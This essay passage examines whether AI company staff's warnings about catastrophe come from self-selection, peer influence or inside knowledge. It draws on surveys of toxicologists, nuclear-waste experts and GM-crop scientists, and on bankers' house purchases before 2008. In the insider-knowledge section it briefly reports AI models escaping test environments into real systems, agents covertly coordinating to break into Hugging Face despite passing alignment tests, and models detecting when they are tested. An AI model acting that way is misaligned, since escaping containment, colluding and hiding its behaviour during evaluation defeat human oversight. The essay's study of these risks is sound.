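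A signature also doesn't show how worried someone is. The statement gives no probability, so a person who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%. The Decoder observed that the signatories did not agree with one another, and their published comments show this. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and asked that it be introduced intentionally.

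### The case that believers join

Long before these warnings, AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, argued in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that researchers' predictions are biased by selection, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to enter the field. "Optimistic" here means expecting human-level AI soon, whether or not that would be good. Those who expect human-level AI soonest have the most reason to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.

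The group tested this on a set of published predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people from other backgrounds, though the samples for that comparison were small and hard to classify. Of the 41 predictions since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. AGI researchers made nearly a third of them despite being a small part of the field, which pulled the overall forecast earlier.

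AI Impacts acknowledged that AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more, or because of wishful thinking or self-serving bias. It therefore treated the two-decade gap as a likely upper limit on the selection effect. Even that limit may be too high. By 2026 AI systems were making new discoveries in mathematics and writing most of the code at the companies that built them, so the people who gave early dates may have understood something that their colleagues missed.

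A weak link between belief and career choice can produce a large difference. Imagine giving everyone in a field two scores, one for how strongly they believe in powerful AI and one for how inclined they are to join a company building it. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.3. This is modest: differences in belief account for only 9% of the variation in people's inclination to join, leaving the rest to pay, skills, location and so on. If the most inclined 1% join, their inclination averages 2.67 standard deviations above the field's. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.) Their belief then averages

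0.3 × 2.67 = 0.8

standard deviations above the field's. About 80% of them believe more strongly than the average person in the field does.

In general, the shift is r × φ(t) ÷ p, where r is the correlation, p is the share of people who join, t is the score that only this share exceeds, and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at that score. For p = 1%, t is 2.33 and φ(t) is 0.0267, so φ(t) ÷ p is the 2.67 above. The next table shows the shift in average belief, in standard deviations, for other values.

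| Correlation between belief and joining | Top 10% join | Top 1% join | Top 0.1% join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.68 |

The correlation affects the shift more than the companies' selectivity does. Admitting a tenth as many people raises the shift from 0.80 to 1.01, whereas raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it to 1.33. However, nobody seems to have measured the correlation.

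Now suppose the belief is about the risk of catastrophe, the field's typical estimate is 5% (odds of 1 to 19), and each standard deviation multiplies the odds by four. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations roughly triples the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The company's typical employee would then give an estimate nearly three times the field's, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind. The 99% who stayed outside would hardly differ from the field as a whole, because removing such a small group shifts their average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

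People can believe that AI will be powerful without believing that it will be dangerous, and those who believe both may refuse to build it. If so, the correlation between fear and joining could be negative, and the same formula would predict unusually calm staff. The correlation may also differ in sign between companies. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which gives a worried researcher a reason to apply there. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well. The shares of staff who signed the July statement are consistent with this difference.

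Companies sometimes recruit people whose concern is already well known. The week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Christiano wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment. He had worked on alignment for years, so his new access as a director can hardly have caused his concern.

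The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, offers a harsher version of the selection account. He suspects that AI leaders and many of their employees hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, though he admits he is guessing about their motives. The phrase "deep believers", which has come up in interviews with company staff, fits his description. Even if he is right, people can hold a correct belief for bad reasons, so we can't tell from their ideology whether AI is dangerous. Outspoken critics are also a selected group, since people who find AI's risks exaggerated are the most likely to write essays attacking the warnings.

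### Could the alarm be marketing?

A cruder suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. A technology that could end civilisation sounds like one that could also transform the economy, and investors will pay a great deal for a share in it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a planned public share sale that could have valued it at $2 trillion.

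If staff exaggerate their fears to raise the value of their shares, that is a reporting effect. If owning shares leads them to sincerely believe in AI's enormous power, that is an influence effect. Either would make an estimate from insiders too high.

The details of the warnings do not fit the marketing theory very well. A company hoping to attract investors would hardly want its head of alignment research to announce that it had no plan for its most serious problem. If the theory were right, official representatives would also be the keenest to cite frightening figures. In New York they gave none, and talked instead about safety and how AI was already improving people's lives. A milder version of the theory is harder to dismiss. A company may tolerate public alarm from its staff because the alarm does little harm to its business, while discouraging criticism that would do more.

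### The case that insiders know more

Staff can observe AI systems before the public does. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. Employees working on such a model have evidence that no outside expert can obtain.

Insiders also see how carefully their colleagues work. Coxon told the council that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models detect that they are being tested. An outsider who reads only the published test scores could easily overestimate how much they prove.

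Some comments on the July statement suggest that staff changed their minds after they joined. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan of Google, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote that in recent years the speed of progress had come as a surprise every few months. Someone hired for an extreme belief in rapid progress should not be surprised by it. But only 76 signatories left comments, and people whose views had changed dramatically may have been more likely to comment.

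Much of the evidence that worried employees cite is already public. Marks pointed to AI models that had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the council about agents whose alignment test scores looked acceptable but who secretly coordinated to break into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI itself had disclosed. Outside experts can assess such cases directly. If they raise their risk estimates because of an incident, they should not raise them again because an insider finds it alarming.

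Employees may know more than they can say. When Kokotajlo and others published an open letter about OpenAI in 2024, their specific allegations were thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that confidentiality agreements were one possible explanation. Vague warnings are therefore poor evidence either that staff have nothing to reveal or that they are hiding something terrible.

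How much weight an insider's view deserves also depends on the claim. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Working at Anthropic helps less in judging whether AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because that also depends on, among other things, how fast other companies advance, what governments do and whether superintelligence is possible that soon. A panel could accept Hubinger's account of the company's safety research and still give a very different probability.

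### What a costly warning proves

People usually give more weight to a statement that harms the speaker's interests. If a car dealer advises a customer not to buy a car, the customer has little reason to suspect a sales trick. For the same reason, Alan Rodgman's private warning about cigarette smoke is more persuasive than a public denial by his employer.

Coxon's resignation has some of this character. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused both companies, so it is hard to see how he could have meant the warning to make him money. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

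The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Someone who joined an AI company already convinced of the danger might make the same sacrifice as someone convinced later by a frightening test result. The sacrifice helps to rule out a reporting effect, but a selection or influence effect could still explain the warning.

The people who issued warnings also took different risks. Hubinger criticised his own employer's readiness while still working there, which took some courage, but a person who leads alignment research may gain influence and resources if others consider the problem urgent. The July signatories had their companies' endorsement and risked the least. An organiser who wants to give extra weight to testimony against interest would do well to ask what each person stood to lose, since not every alarming statement by an employee goes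 against that employee's interest.

### How far should a warning move an outsider?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more exact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real. An outsider might start with a 10% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. This figure and the others here are invented.

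Suppose that staff would raise the alarm with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an alarm changes the outsider's odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Now suppose that the company has hired so many believers that the two figures are 96% and 80%. The ratio falls to 1.2, so the same alarm changes the odds only to 1.2:9 and raises the probability to about 12%.

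In a company full of believers, an outsider would learn more from the staff being calm than from their being alarmed. With the second set of figures, the staff would have a 4% chance of staying calm if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. Hearing that they were calm would lower the outsider's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%, compared with about 5% in the company without selection.

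The number of warnings matters much less than their independence. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, raising the outsider's probability from 10% to about 41%. If all ten people came from the same circle, read the same documents and persuaded one another, their warnings might count as little more than one, leaving the probability near 12%. The July signatories are somewhere between these extremes. They work for rival companies, which makes them somewhat independent, but many share a professional background and have followed the same public incidents.

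Coxon's own account suggests that colleagues can amplify one another's fears. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Those fears were about rivals, not AI, but people who reinforce one another's opinions on one subject may well do so on the other.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different reason why people close to a technology might be uneasy about it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not always grow with knowledge of it. In the best-known example, from his research on nuclear missiles, the people who produced knowledge about missile accuracy were often less certain of it than people one step away who relied on it. Those most hostile to the missiles, such as politicians who favoured bombers, were the least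 certain of all. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips at the committed users, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

The people who produce a figure know about awkward test results, adjustments and assumptions that may not appear in the final report, while its users mostly see only the figure. This may also explain why the space shuttle's engineers and managers gave different estimates of its risk.

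In an AI company, the researchers who train and test models would be the producers, while sales staff, policy staff and some executives would be the users. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the researchers should have less confidence in the company's safeguards than these other staff. The New York hearing is roughly consistent with this, since policy staff stressed their companies' commitment to safety and former researchers described weaknesses in it. An organiser who recruits "industry experts" from public-facing jobs could get much more reassuring answers than one who recruits researchers at the same company.

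The pattern explains researchers' doubts about control better than their alarm as a whole. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% must doubt the safeguards and also think it fairly likely that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone. MacKenzie's producers tend to doubt what their technology can do, whereas the alarmed AI researchers are impressed by theirs. Selection may explain some of that belief in AI's power, while close experience of the safeguards may explain the doubts about control.

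Being uncertain about a risk is also different from estimating that it is high. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher who says 10% for this reason might consider 3% or 25% equally defensible. Organisers can check for this by asking for a range as well as a single figure.

Critics have also questioned the trough itself. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about a reading group's discussion, objects that the graph treats political opposition as distance from the work, when an opponent of missiles might understand them very well. Lahsen (2005) studied climate modellers and found that the line between producers and users of models was hard to draw, and that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their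 models' shortcomings. An AI company's researchers could likewise overlook problems that an outside tester notices, so closeness to the work alone does not make them the best judges.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned fits both explanations. Senior staff see more, so their concern may come from what they know. But many of them probably also joined earlier, when few people took powerful AI seriously and only strong believers would have built a career on it. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence on which their predictions differ.

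| Observation | Expected if believers joined | Expected if insiders know more |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' estimates when they were hired | Already high | Close to those of similar people who did not join |
| Employees hired in the same year, with and without access to unreleased models | Similar estimates | Higher estimates among those with access |
| Outside experts who see the same confidential evidence | Little change | Estimates move towards those of insiders |
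| Employees of different companies with equally advanced models | Estimates differ with the kind of people each company attracts | Similar estimates |
| Staff who arrived because their old employer was bought | Calmer than colleagues who applied | As worried as colleagues with the same access |

The evidence on these points is slight and mixed. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in the share of employees who signed the statement supports the explanation that believers join, if the two companies' models are about equally advanced. The difference could also reflect different colleagues, a different mix of jobs or a more energetic campaign for signatures. The surprise that Rahtz and Chan describe supports the explanation that insiders know more.

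Influence from colleagues complicates several of the comparisons. Employees who were calm when hired and are worried three years later may have learned something alarming, or may have absorbed the opinions of worried colleagues. The timing would help to separate the two. Information is the more likely cause if estimates jump after a particular test result, mainly among the people who saw it, while influence is more likely if estimates rise with each year in the company regardless of what anyone has seen.

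The most informative test would be to show the confidential evidence to outsiders, ideally chosen without regard to their opinions of AI, and record their risk estimates before and after. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to unreleased models, so this may be possible only with a few people under confidentiality agreements. Asking new employees for their estimates on their first day would be far easier. If the companies had started doing this in 2023, they could now compare the first-day estimates of the people who signed the July statement with their current ones.

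## Do experts' risk judgements differ by employer? Chemicals, nuclear waste and biotechnology

A survey can ask many members of a profession the same question, not just those who chose to warn the public, and compare their answers by employer. Researchers ran several such surveys in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments were deciding how strictly to regulate chemicals and what to do with nuclear waste. Later surveys covered genetically modified (GM) crops. Most of the questions had no settled scientific answer, so the results cannot show who was right, but they give some idea of how much a panel's opinion might shift if its organiser recruited more people from industry.

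### When a chemical causes cancer in rats

Researchers cannot expose people to a suspected carcinogen, so regulators depend heavily on tests in rats and mice. Somebody then has to judge what a tumour in a rat implies for a person who receives a much smaller dose. In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a standard way of making these judgements. The hearings on the proposal drew more participants than any others in the agency's history, and participants' positions on the science seemed to depend partly on where they worked.

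*The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986) tested that impression through interviews with 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who specialise in workplace hazards. Lynn asked them whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to people. Of those working in industry, 27% agreed, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government.

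Lynn chose people at random within each type of employer and profession, in New York, Cincinnati and parts of North Carolina. In most groups 75% to 85% responded to the first postcard. Physicians in industry and universities responded less readily, and Lynn filled those quotas with follow-up calls. The employer gap persisted after Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background.

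However, the physicians were not all selected the same way. Those in industry came from a professional association's membership list, while heads of university departments and government agencies supplied the names of physicians who worked there. A department head might suggest like-minded colleagues, so the difference in selection could account for a little of the gap.

Another question was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. 80% of industry scientists thought so, compared with 37% of government scientists. Most academics agreed with industry, although they had been closer to government on the animal tests. The US National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds, which left plenty of room for judgement.

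Of the industry scientists Lynn interviewed, 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. But 67% wanted to keep the existing rules protecting workers from such risks, whereas 80% of government scientists wanted stricter ones. An organiser could therefore recruit industry experts who sincerely cared about safety and still get a more reassuring answer.

### Toxicologists in three countries

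Toxicologists in the United States, Canada and Britain later answered a similar question about whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals is enough to be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic summarise the 1988 American survey in *Intuitive Toxicology*. They published the full results in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus. The survey had 170 respondents from the Society of Toxicology, but the summary gives no response rate. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports the Canadian survey, which was sent to all 490 members of the national toxicology society in 1993. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports the British survey, which was sent to all 857 members of the British society in 1994. The table shows the share of each group who accepted that cancer in animals points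 to cancer in people, with Lynn's results for comparison.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US occupational health specialists | 136 | 75–85% in most groups | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| US toxicologists | 170 | Not given | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 150 | 31% | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| British toxicologists | 312 | 36% | 30% | 39% | 35% |

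The gap between industry and university toxicologists was about 27 points in the American survey, 16 in the Canadian and 10 in the British. The decline may reflect differences between countries or a change over time. It may also reflect who replied, since about two thirds of the toxicologists surveyed in Canada and Britain did not reply.

Chance could explain either of the smaller gaps on its own. The Canadian employer groups had between 37 and 60 members each, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 20 points even when the populations they come from do not. The British groups were larger, but could still differ by about 13 points in the same way. Industry had the lowest share in all four surveys, which is more persuasive evidence. If employers made no difference and the order of the three groups were random, this would happen about once in 81 times.

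### Trusting the test until it finds cancer

When Slovic and colleagues asked British toxicologists whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, 52% of those in industry said yes, compared with 37% of academics. When the question was about an animal test that had found cancer, agreement fell to 30% in industry and rose slightly, to 39%, among academics. A general distrust of animal testing therefore seems unlikely to explain why industry toxicologists were more doubtful about the cancer result.

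The Canadian results were similar but less striking. Slovic and colleagues found hardly any difference between employers on the general question, but when the question specified a finding of cancer, agreement fell by 26 points among respondents in industry and by about 13 points among those in universities. The American industry toxicologists also had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues in animal tests generally, and less in tests that found cancer.

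This looks like motivated reasoning, because the industry scientists became most sceptical when a result was bad for a product. But industry toxicologists also had more experience of product testing than academics, so they may have had better reasons to discount a positive result. Cancer tests often use very high doses, and 86% of the British respondents thought such tests overestimate human risk because some tumours arise only from the effects of those doses. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could show all the toxicologists the same detailed test report twice, changing only whether their employer sells the product.

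The Canadian and British questionnaires included real test results, with the chemicals' names hidden. Only eight of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with the US National Toxicology Program's expert panel on all four animal studies of one chemical. Much of the disagreement among experts was therefore unrelated to their employers, so a small panel could give an unusual answer even if its mix of employers were perfectly balanced.

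### Nuclear waste and the meaning of "government"

Government scientists were more cautious than industry scientists in all four surveys about chemicals. However, a large survey about nuclear waste suggests that experts' caution doesn't depend simply on whether they work in the public or private sector.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the opinions of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and scientists in private research laboratories. But scientists in federal organisations were closer in their views to the consultants than to other public employees.

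A likely reason is that the federal government had produced much of the waste and needed somewhere to put it, while states and towns faced having it stored nearby. If so, an employer's stake in the technology matters more than whether the employer is public or private. An organiser who replaced company engineers with staff from a federal nuclear laboratory might think the panel had become independent even though its outlook had barely changed.

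The researchers also found that life scientists saw more risk from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. The effect of employer was independent of field, so it was not just a result of physicists and biologists working in different places. Both the employer and field effects were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a small difference can be significant. With two groups of 500, a gap of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would be enough.

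The sample appears to be the one Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues had described two years earlier in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, since both contain exactly 1,011 scientists. They wrote to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, and 67% responded. That is a much higher rate than the toxicologists', but both states had large federal nuclear facilities and may have had an unusual mix of scientists. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the work.

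Employer differences also affect disputes over who should sit on official panels. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes how the National Academy of Sciences chose a committee to review the effects of low doses of radiation. The committee had to consider whether cancer risk stays roughly proportional to dose however small the dose is, or whether there is a threshold. The choice of safety standard could change government clean-up and disposal costs by more than a trillion dollars. Critics of nuclear power complained that the nominees favoured weaker standards, and the Academy made several modest changes to the membership. In 2005 the committee reported that the evidence for the proportional model had grown stronger, contrary to what its critics had feared. It is unclear whether the changes affected this conclusion, since the original nominees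 might also have reached it.

### Genetically modified crops

In biotechnology, the clearest comparison comes from a small Scandinavian study, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) identified nearly 70 scientists by contacting universities, public research institutes and companies, and interviewed 62 of them. Some worked for companies, some in universities with partial industry funding, and others had only public funding. Their fields were ecology, conventional plant breeding, and molecular biology and related disciplines.

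The scientists ranked 36 statements about GM crops from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could place only one statement at each extreme and had to put six at zero, so they had to decide which opinions mattered most to them. The researchers then grouped people with similar rankings, a technique called Q methodology. Two groups together included 92% of the sample. One was moderately negative about GM crops and emphasised how little anyone knew about their effects. The other was positive and thought the crops posed no unique risks compared with conventional ones.

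Every scientist employed by the GM industry was in the positive group, and no ecologist was. The division is much sharper than in the surveys of toxicologists, but the method groups people by outlook and does not measure how large a risk they expect. Someone in the negative group could think serious harm was unlikely and still object to how little evidence there was. The study also cannot show how common each outlook was among Scandinavian scientists, because it included only 62 people, whom universities and firms had helped to identify.

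Kvakkestad and colleagues found that research funding also had a significant effect on a scientist's outlook. Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 published studies of the health risks and nutritional value of GM products and found no clear association between industry funding alone and the outcome, but studies with an industry-employed author were much more likely to favour the product. The two funding results are compatible, because the first concerns scientists' opinions and the second concerns published results. A company's scientists may also publish mostly on products that did well in earlier tests, which would make their papers favourable even if they reported every experiment honestly.

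Anyone screening a panel for conflicts should therefore ask about employment and funding separately. A single "industry ties" category would group a company's employee with a professor who once received a grant from it, though the employee's judgement may differ more from other experts' than the professor's does.

### Ties to one company or to several

Whether an expert has ties to one company or several can also matter. The US Food and Drug Administration often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a new drug. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour, but those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency.

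The second group had more ties to industry, so counting ties would have flagged the wrong people. Experts who work for several rival companies may be in demand because they are good, and no single company's success matters much to them. An expert who advises only one company may depend on it more, or may have agreed to the work because the company's drug looked promising. The votes do not distinguish between these possibilities. They also reflect both a drug's benefits and its risks, so a member could vote for approval while thinking the drug quite dangerous.

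### Discipline, politics and gender

Companies do not hire scientists at random, so a difference in risk judgements between employers may reflect the kinds of scientists they employ. Suppose that 80% of molecular biologists and 20% of ecologists think a GM crop is safe, wherever they work. If a company's scientists are 90% molecular biologists and 10% ecologists, 74% of them will think the crop is safe. In a university with equal numbers of each, 50% will. This 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix of disciplines, not from any effect of the employer on scientists' judgements.

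That difference still matters to a panel organiser, because recruiting from the company would raise the share of panellists who think the crop safe, whatever the reason. But the best remedy would be to invite more ecologists, since replacing the company's molecular biologists with university ones would achieve nothing. Comparing people in the same discipline helps to show whether the employer itself affects their judgements, while the unadjusted gap better predicts what will happen if an organiser simply recruits from industry.

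Politics may play a similar part. Rothman and Lichter argued in 1987 that some elite groups' concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for deeper ideological criticism of American society. In Lynn's survey, 74% of the industry scientists had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, and conservative respondents were more likely to believe in thresholds. Among respondents whose votes appear in the results, 79% of Reagan voters believed in thresholds, compared with 50% of Jimmy Carter voters.

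A rough calculation from these figures suggests that politics could explain at most 22 points of the 43-point gap that Lynn found, or about half. If belief in thresholds depended only on a person's vote, about 72% of the industry scientists would have believed in them. At least 50% of the government scientists would have too, even if none of them had voted for Reagan. This calculation uses the votes of only 75 people, and one vote is a crude measure of someone's politics. Working in industry may also make people more conservative, in which case part of the political difference is an effect of the job.

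In the nuclear waste survey, by contrast, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. Politics may therefore matter for some technologies and not others, so an organiser cannot assume that balancing a panel politically will also balance its opinions about risk.

Gender seems to explain less, at least among the British toxicologists. Women made up 38% of the academic respondents and 23% of those in industry, and they gave higher risk ratings than men to 27 of 29 hazards. For each of six hazards, academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk. Even if women had been 30 points more likely than men to do so, the larger share of women among academics would have produced a gap of less than five points.

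Two of those six hazards were suntanning and alcoholic drinks. A chemical company has little reason to play down the dangers of sunbathing, so loyalty to an employer is an unlikely explanation. The academics may have been more cautious in general or interpreted "moderate risk" differently.

### The missing evidence on people who change jobs

Each of these studies recorded opinions once and did not follow people as they changed employers, so none can separate a selection effect from an influence effect.

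A better study would question toxicologists while they were still at university and again after some had moved to companies. Suppose the second round matched the American figures, with 22% of industry toxicologists and 49% of academics accepting that cancer in animals points to cancer in people. If only 22% of the future industry staff had accepted this before they left, selection would explain the gap. If 49% of them had accepted it before leaving and 22% afterwards, while the views of those who stayed did not change, the job would be the more likely cause.

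Studying people who leave industry would also be informative. They should stay less worried after leaving if evidence they saw inside a company had reassured them, but they might move back towards outsiders' opinions if they had absorbed colleagues' attitudes or had been careful not to embarrass their employer.

The closest thing to evidence on timing is Lynn's finding that older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. Lynn suggested that this was because the older academics had entered the field in the 1930s and 1940s, when workers' exposures were much higher and the rules of the 1970s would have seemed excessive. If that is right, opinions formed early in a career can last for decades, which makes it more plausible that experts bring their beliefs to an employer than that they acquire them there. But this finding, too, comes from comparing different people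 at one point in time.

Researchers have shown less interest in the question recently. *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, by Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024), compared risk assessors with the public but did not compare assessors by employer. The review *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation* still cites the American survey of toxicologists as evidence that experts disagree.

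### The usual size and direction of the gap

Industry experts were 10 to 27 percentage points less likely than academics to agree that cancer in animals points to cancer in people, and 6 to 42 points less likely than government scientists. The average gap is about 20 points in each case. These gaps are far smaller than the difference between tobacco-affiliated and other reviews of passive smoking, perhaps because the surveys questioned ordinary members of a profession rather than experts whom companies had selected to make their case.

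The direction of the differences was much more consistent than their size. Industry experts were the least worried group in all four surveys about chemicals, and the GM company scientists all took the favourable view. The nuclear waste survey fits the pattern if federal organisations count as having a stake in the technology. On the drug committees, only members whose ties were all to one company fit the pattern.

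A 20-point gap between industry and other experts has a modest effect on most panels. If industry employs 20% of a field's experts but supplies 50% of a panel, it is overrepresented by 30 percentage points, and the share of panellists who accept the animal evidence falls by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. A panel drawn entirely from industry would be 16 points below the field. These changes in agreement cannot be converted into changes in an estimated probability of harm, because an expert who rejects the animal evidence might put a chemical's risk slightly lower or a hundred times lower than a colleague who accepts it.

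## Did bankers believe their own risk estimates?

The toxicologists and engineers in those surveys lost nothing if their answers were wrong, and nobody could check whether they believed what they said. Banking allows better tests. Bankers buy houses with their own money, and their purchases are some evidence of what they expect house prices to do. Banks also report default probabilities to regulators, and researchers can compare these with the defaults that follow.

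### Reading beliefs from house purchases

Before the financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Easy credit helped house prices in 20 large metropolitan areas double between 2000 and 2006, but prices then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that Wall Street had foreseen the crash and kept selling the securities anyway. The official US inquiry reported in 2011 that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

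In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether bankers believed their own risk estimates by examining the home purchases of people who worked in securitisation. A trader who expects a crash may keep selling mortgage securities to earn a bonus, but has no such reason to buy a second home. Personal purchases therefore help to separate what people believe from what their jobs reward them for saying.

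The researchers started from the 1,760 names on the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in January 2006. They drew names at random but took extra people from firms prominent in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. They went through 613 names to get 400 usable ones. Most of those they dropped worked on other kinds of lending, such as credit cards, or had names too common to trace. The 400 were mainly vice presidents and managing directors who priced and traded mortgage securities, not chief executives. Public property records showed which homes they had bought and sold.

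Cheng and colleagues compared the securitisation staff with two other groups of 400 people. The first group were equity analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding. They worked for similar firms and also earned bonuses, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second group were lawyers who did not specialise in property, chosen to match the securitisation staff in age and location.

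Staff who knew a crash was coming might still have kept their homes, because moving is expensive and the date of a crash is hard to guess. A fairer test is whether they avoided buying more property. Buying a first home is weak evidence, because people often do it when they start a family. Cheng and colleagues therefore focused on homeowners who bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one. The table shows the figures for 2005, near the top of the market.

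| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Securitisation staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an additional or more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The securitisation staff bought more and sold less, the opposite of what informed people would have done. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in purchases between securitisation staff and analysts was too large to put down to chance, but the gap with lawyers was not. The comparison also rests on few transactions, since 12.1 per 100 is about 40 purchases at most. The gaps with analysts were smaller in 2004 and 2006.

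The staff's home trading also left them worse off between 2000 and 2010 than if they had kept the homes they started with, and their shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. People who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than people who bought them for investors. This counts against the theory that the sellers knew they were passing on bad loans, because sellers who knew should have been the first to protect themselves.

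Large bonuses could also explain the purchases, since someone who expects prices to fall may still buy a beach house if they can afford the loss. Incomes recorded when people bought homes rose by about $92,000 among securitisation staff between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with about $58,000 among analysts. But if the staff had expected the bonuses to stop, they might have bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, and they did not. They also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs. They seem to have been too optimistic about their own pay as well as about house prices, although the income data are noisy.

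A house purchase is weak evidence about the buyer's other beliefs. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put together mortgage securities called the securities garbage. The writer of such an email could have thought a particular bundle of loans worthless and still expected house prices to hold up in a wealthy suburb. Some staff may also have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show, though this was difficult. Cheng and colleagues accept that a rational person with all the industry's information might not have spotted the bubble. Their results are therefore better evidence that most staff did not foresee the crash than that they were deluding themselves.

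### Who goes to the conference

Recruiting from a conference list could have made bankers look more optimistic than they were as a group. Everyone on the list was still in the business at the height of the boom, and employers had presumably sent most of them to the conference in Las Vegas. Somebody who foresaw the crash might have left the industry in 2005 and so been missing from the list. The analysts also had to be in their jobs in 2006 to enter the study, but their decision to stay had little to do with house prices.

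The extra sampling from firms at the centre of the crisis may have shifted the results in the same direction. Staff at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis did worse with their own homes than staff at the firms whose shares did best. But 239 of the 400 people sampled worked for investors, including hedge funds, which had good reason to look for trouble.

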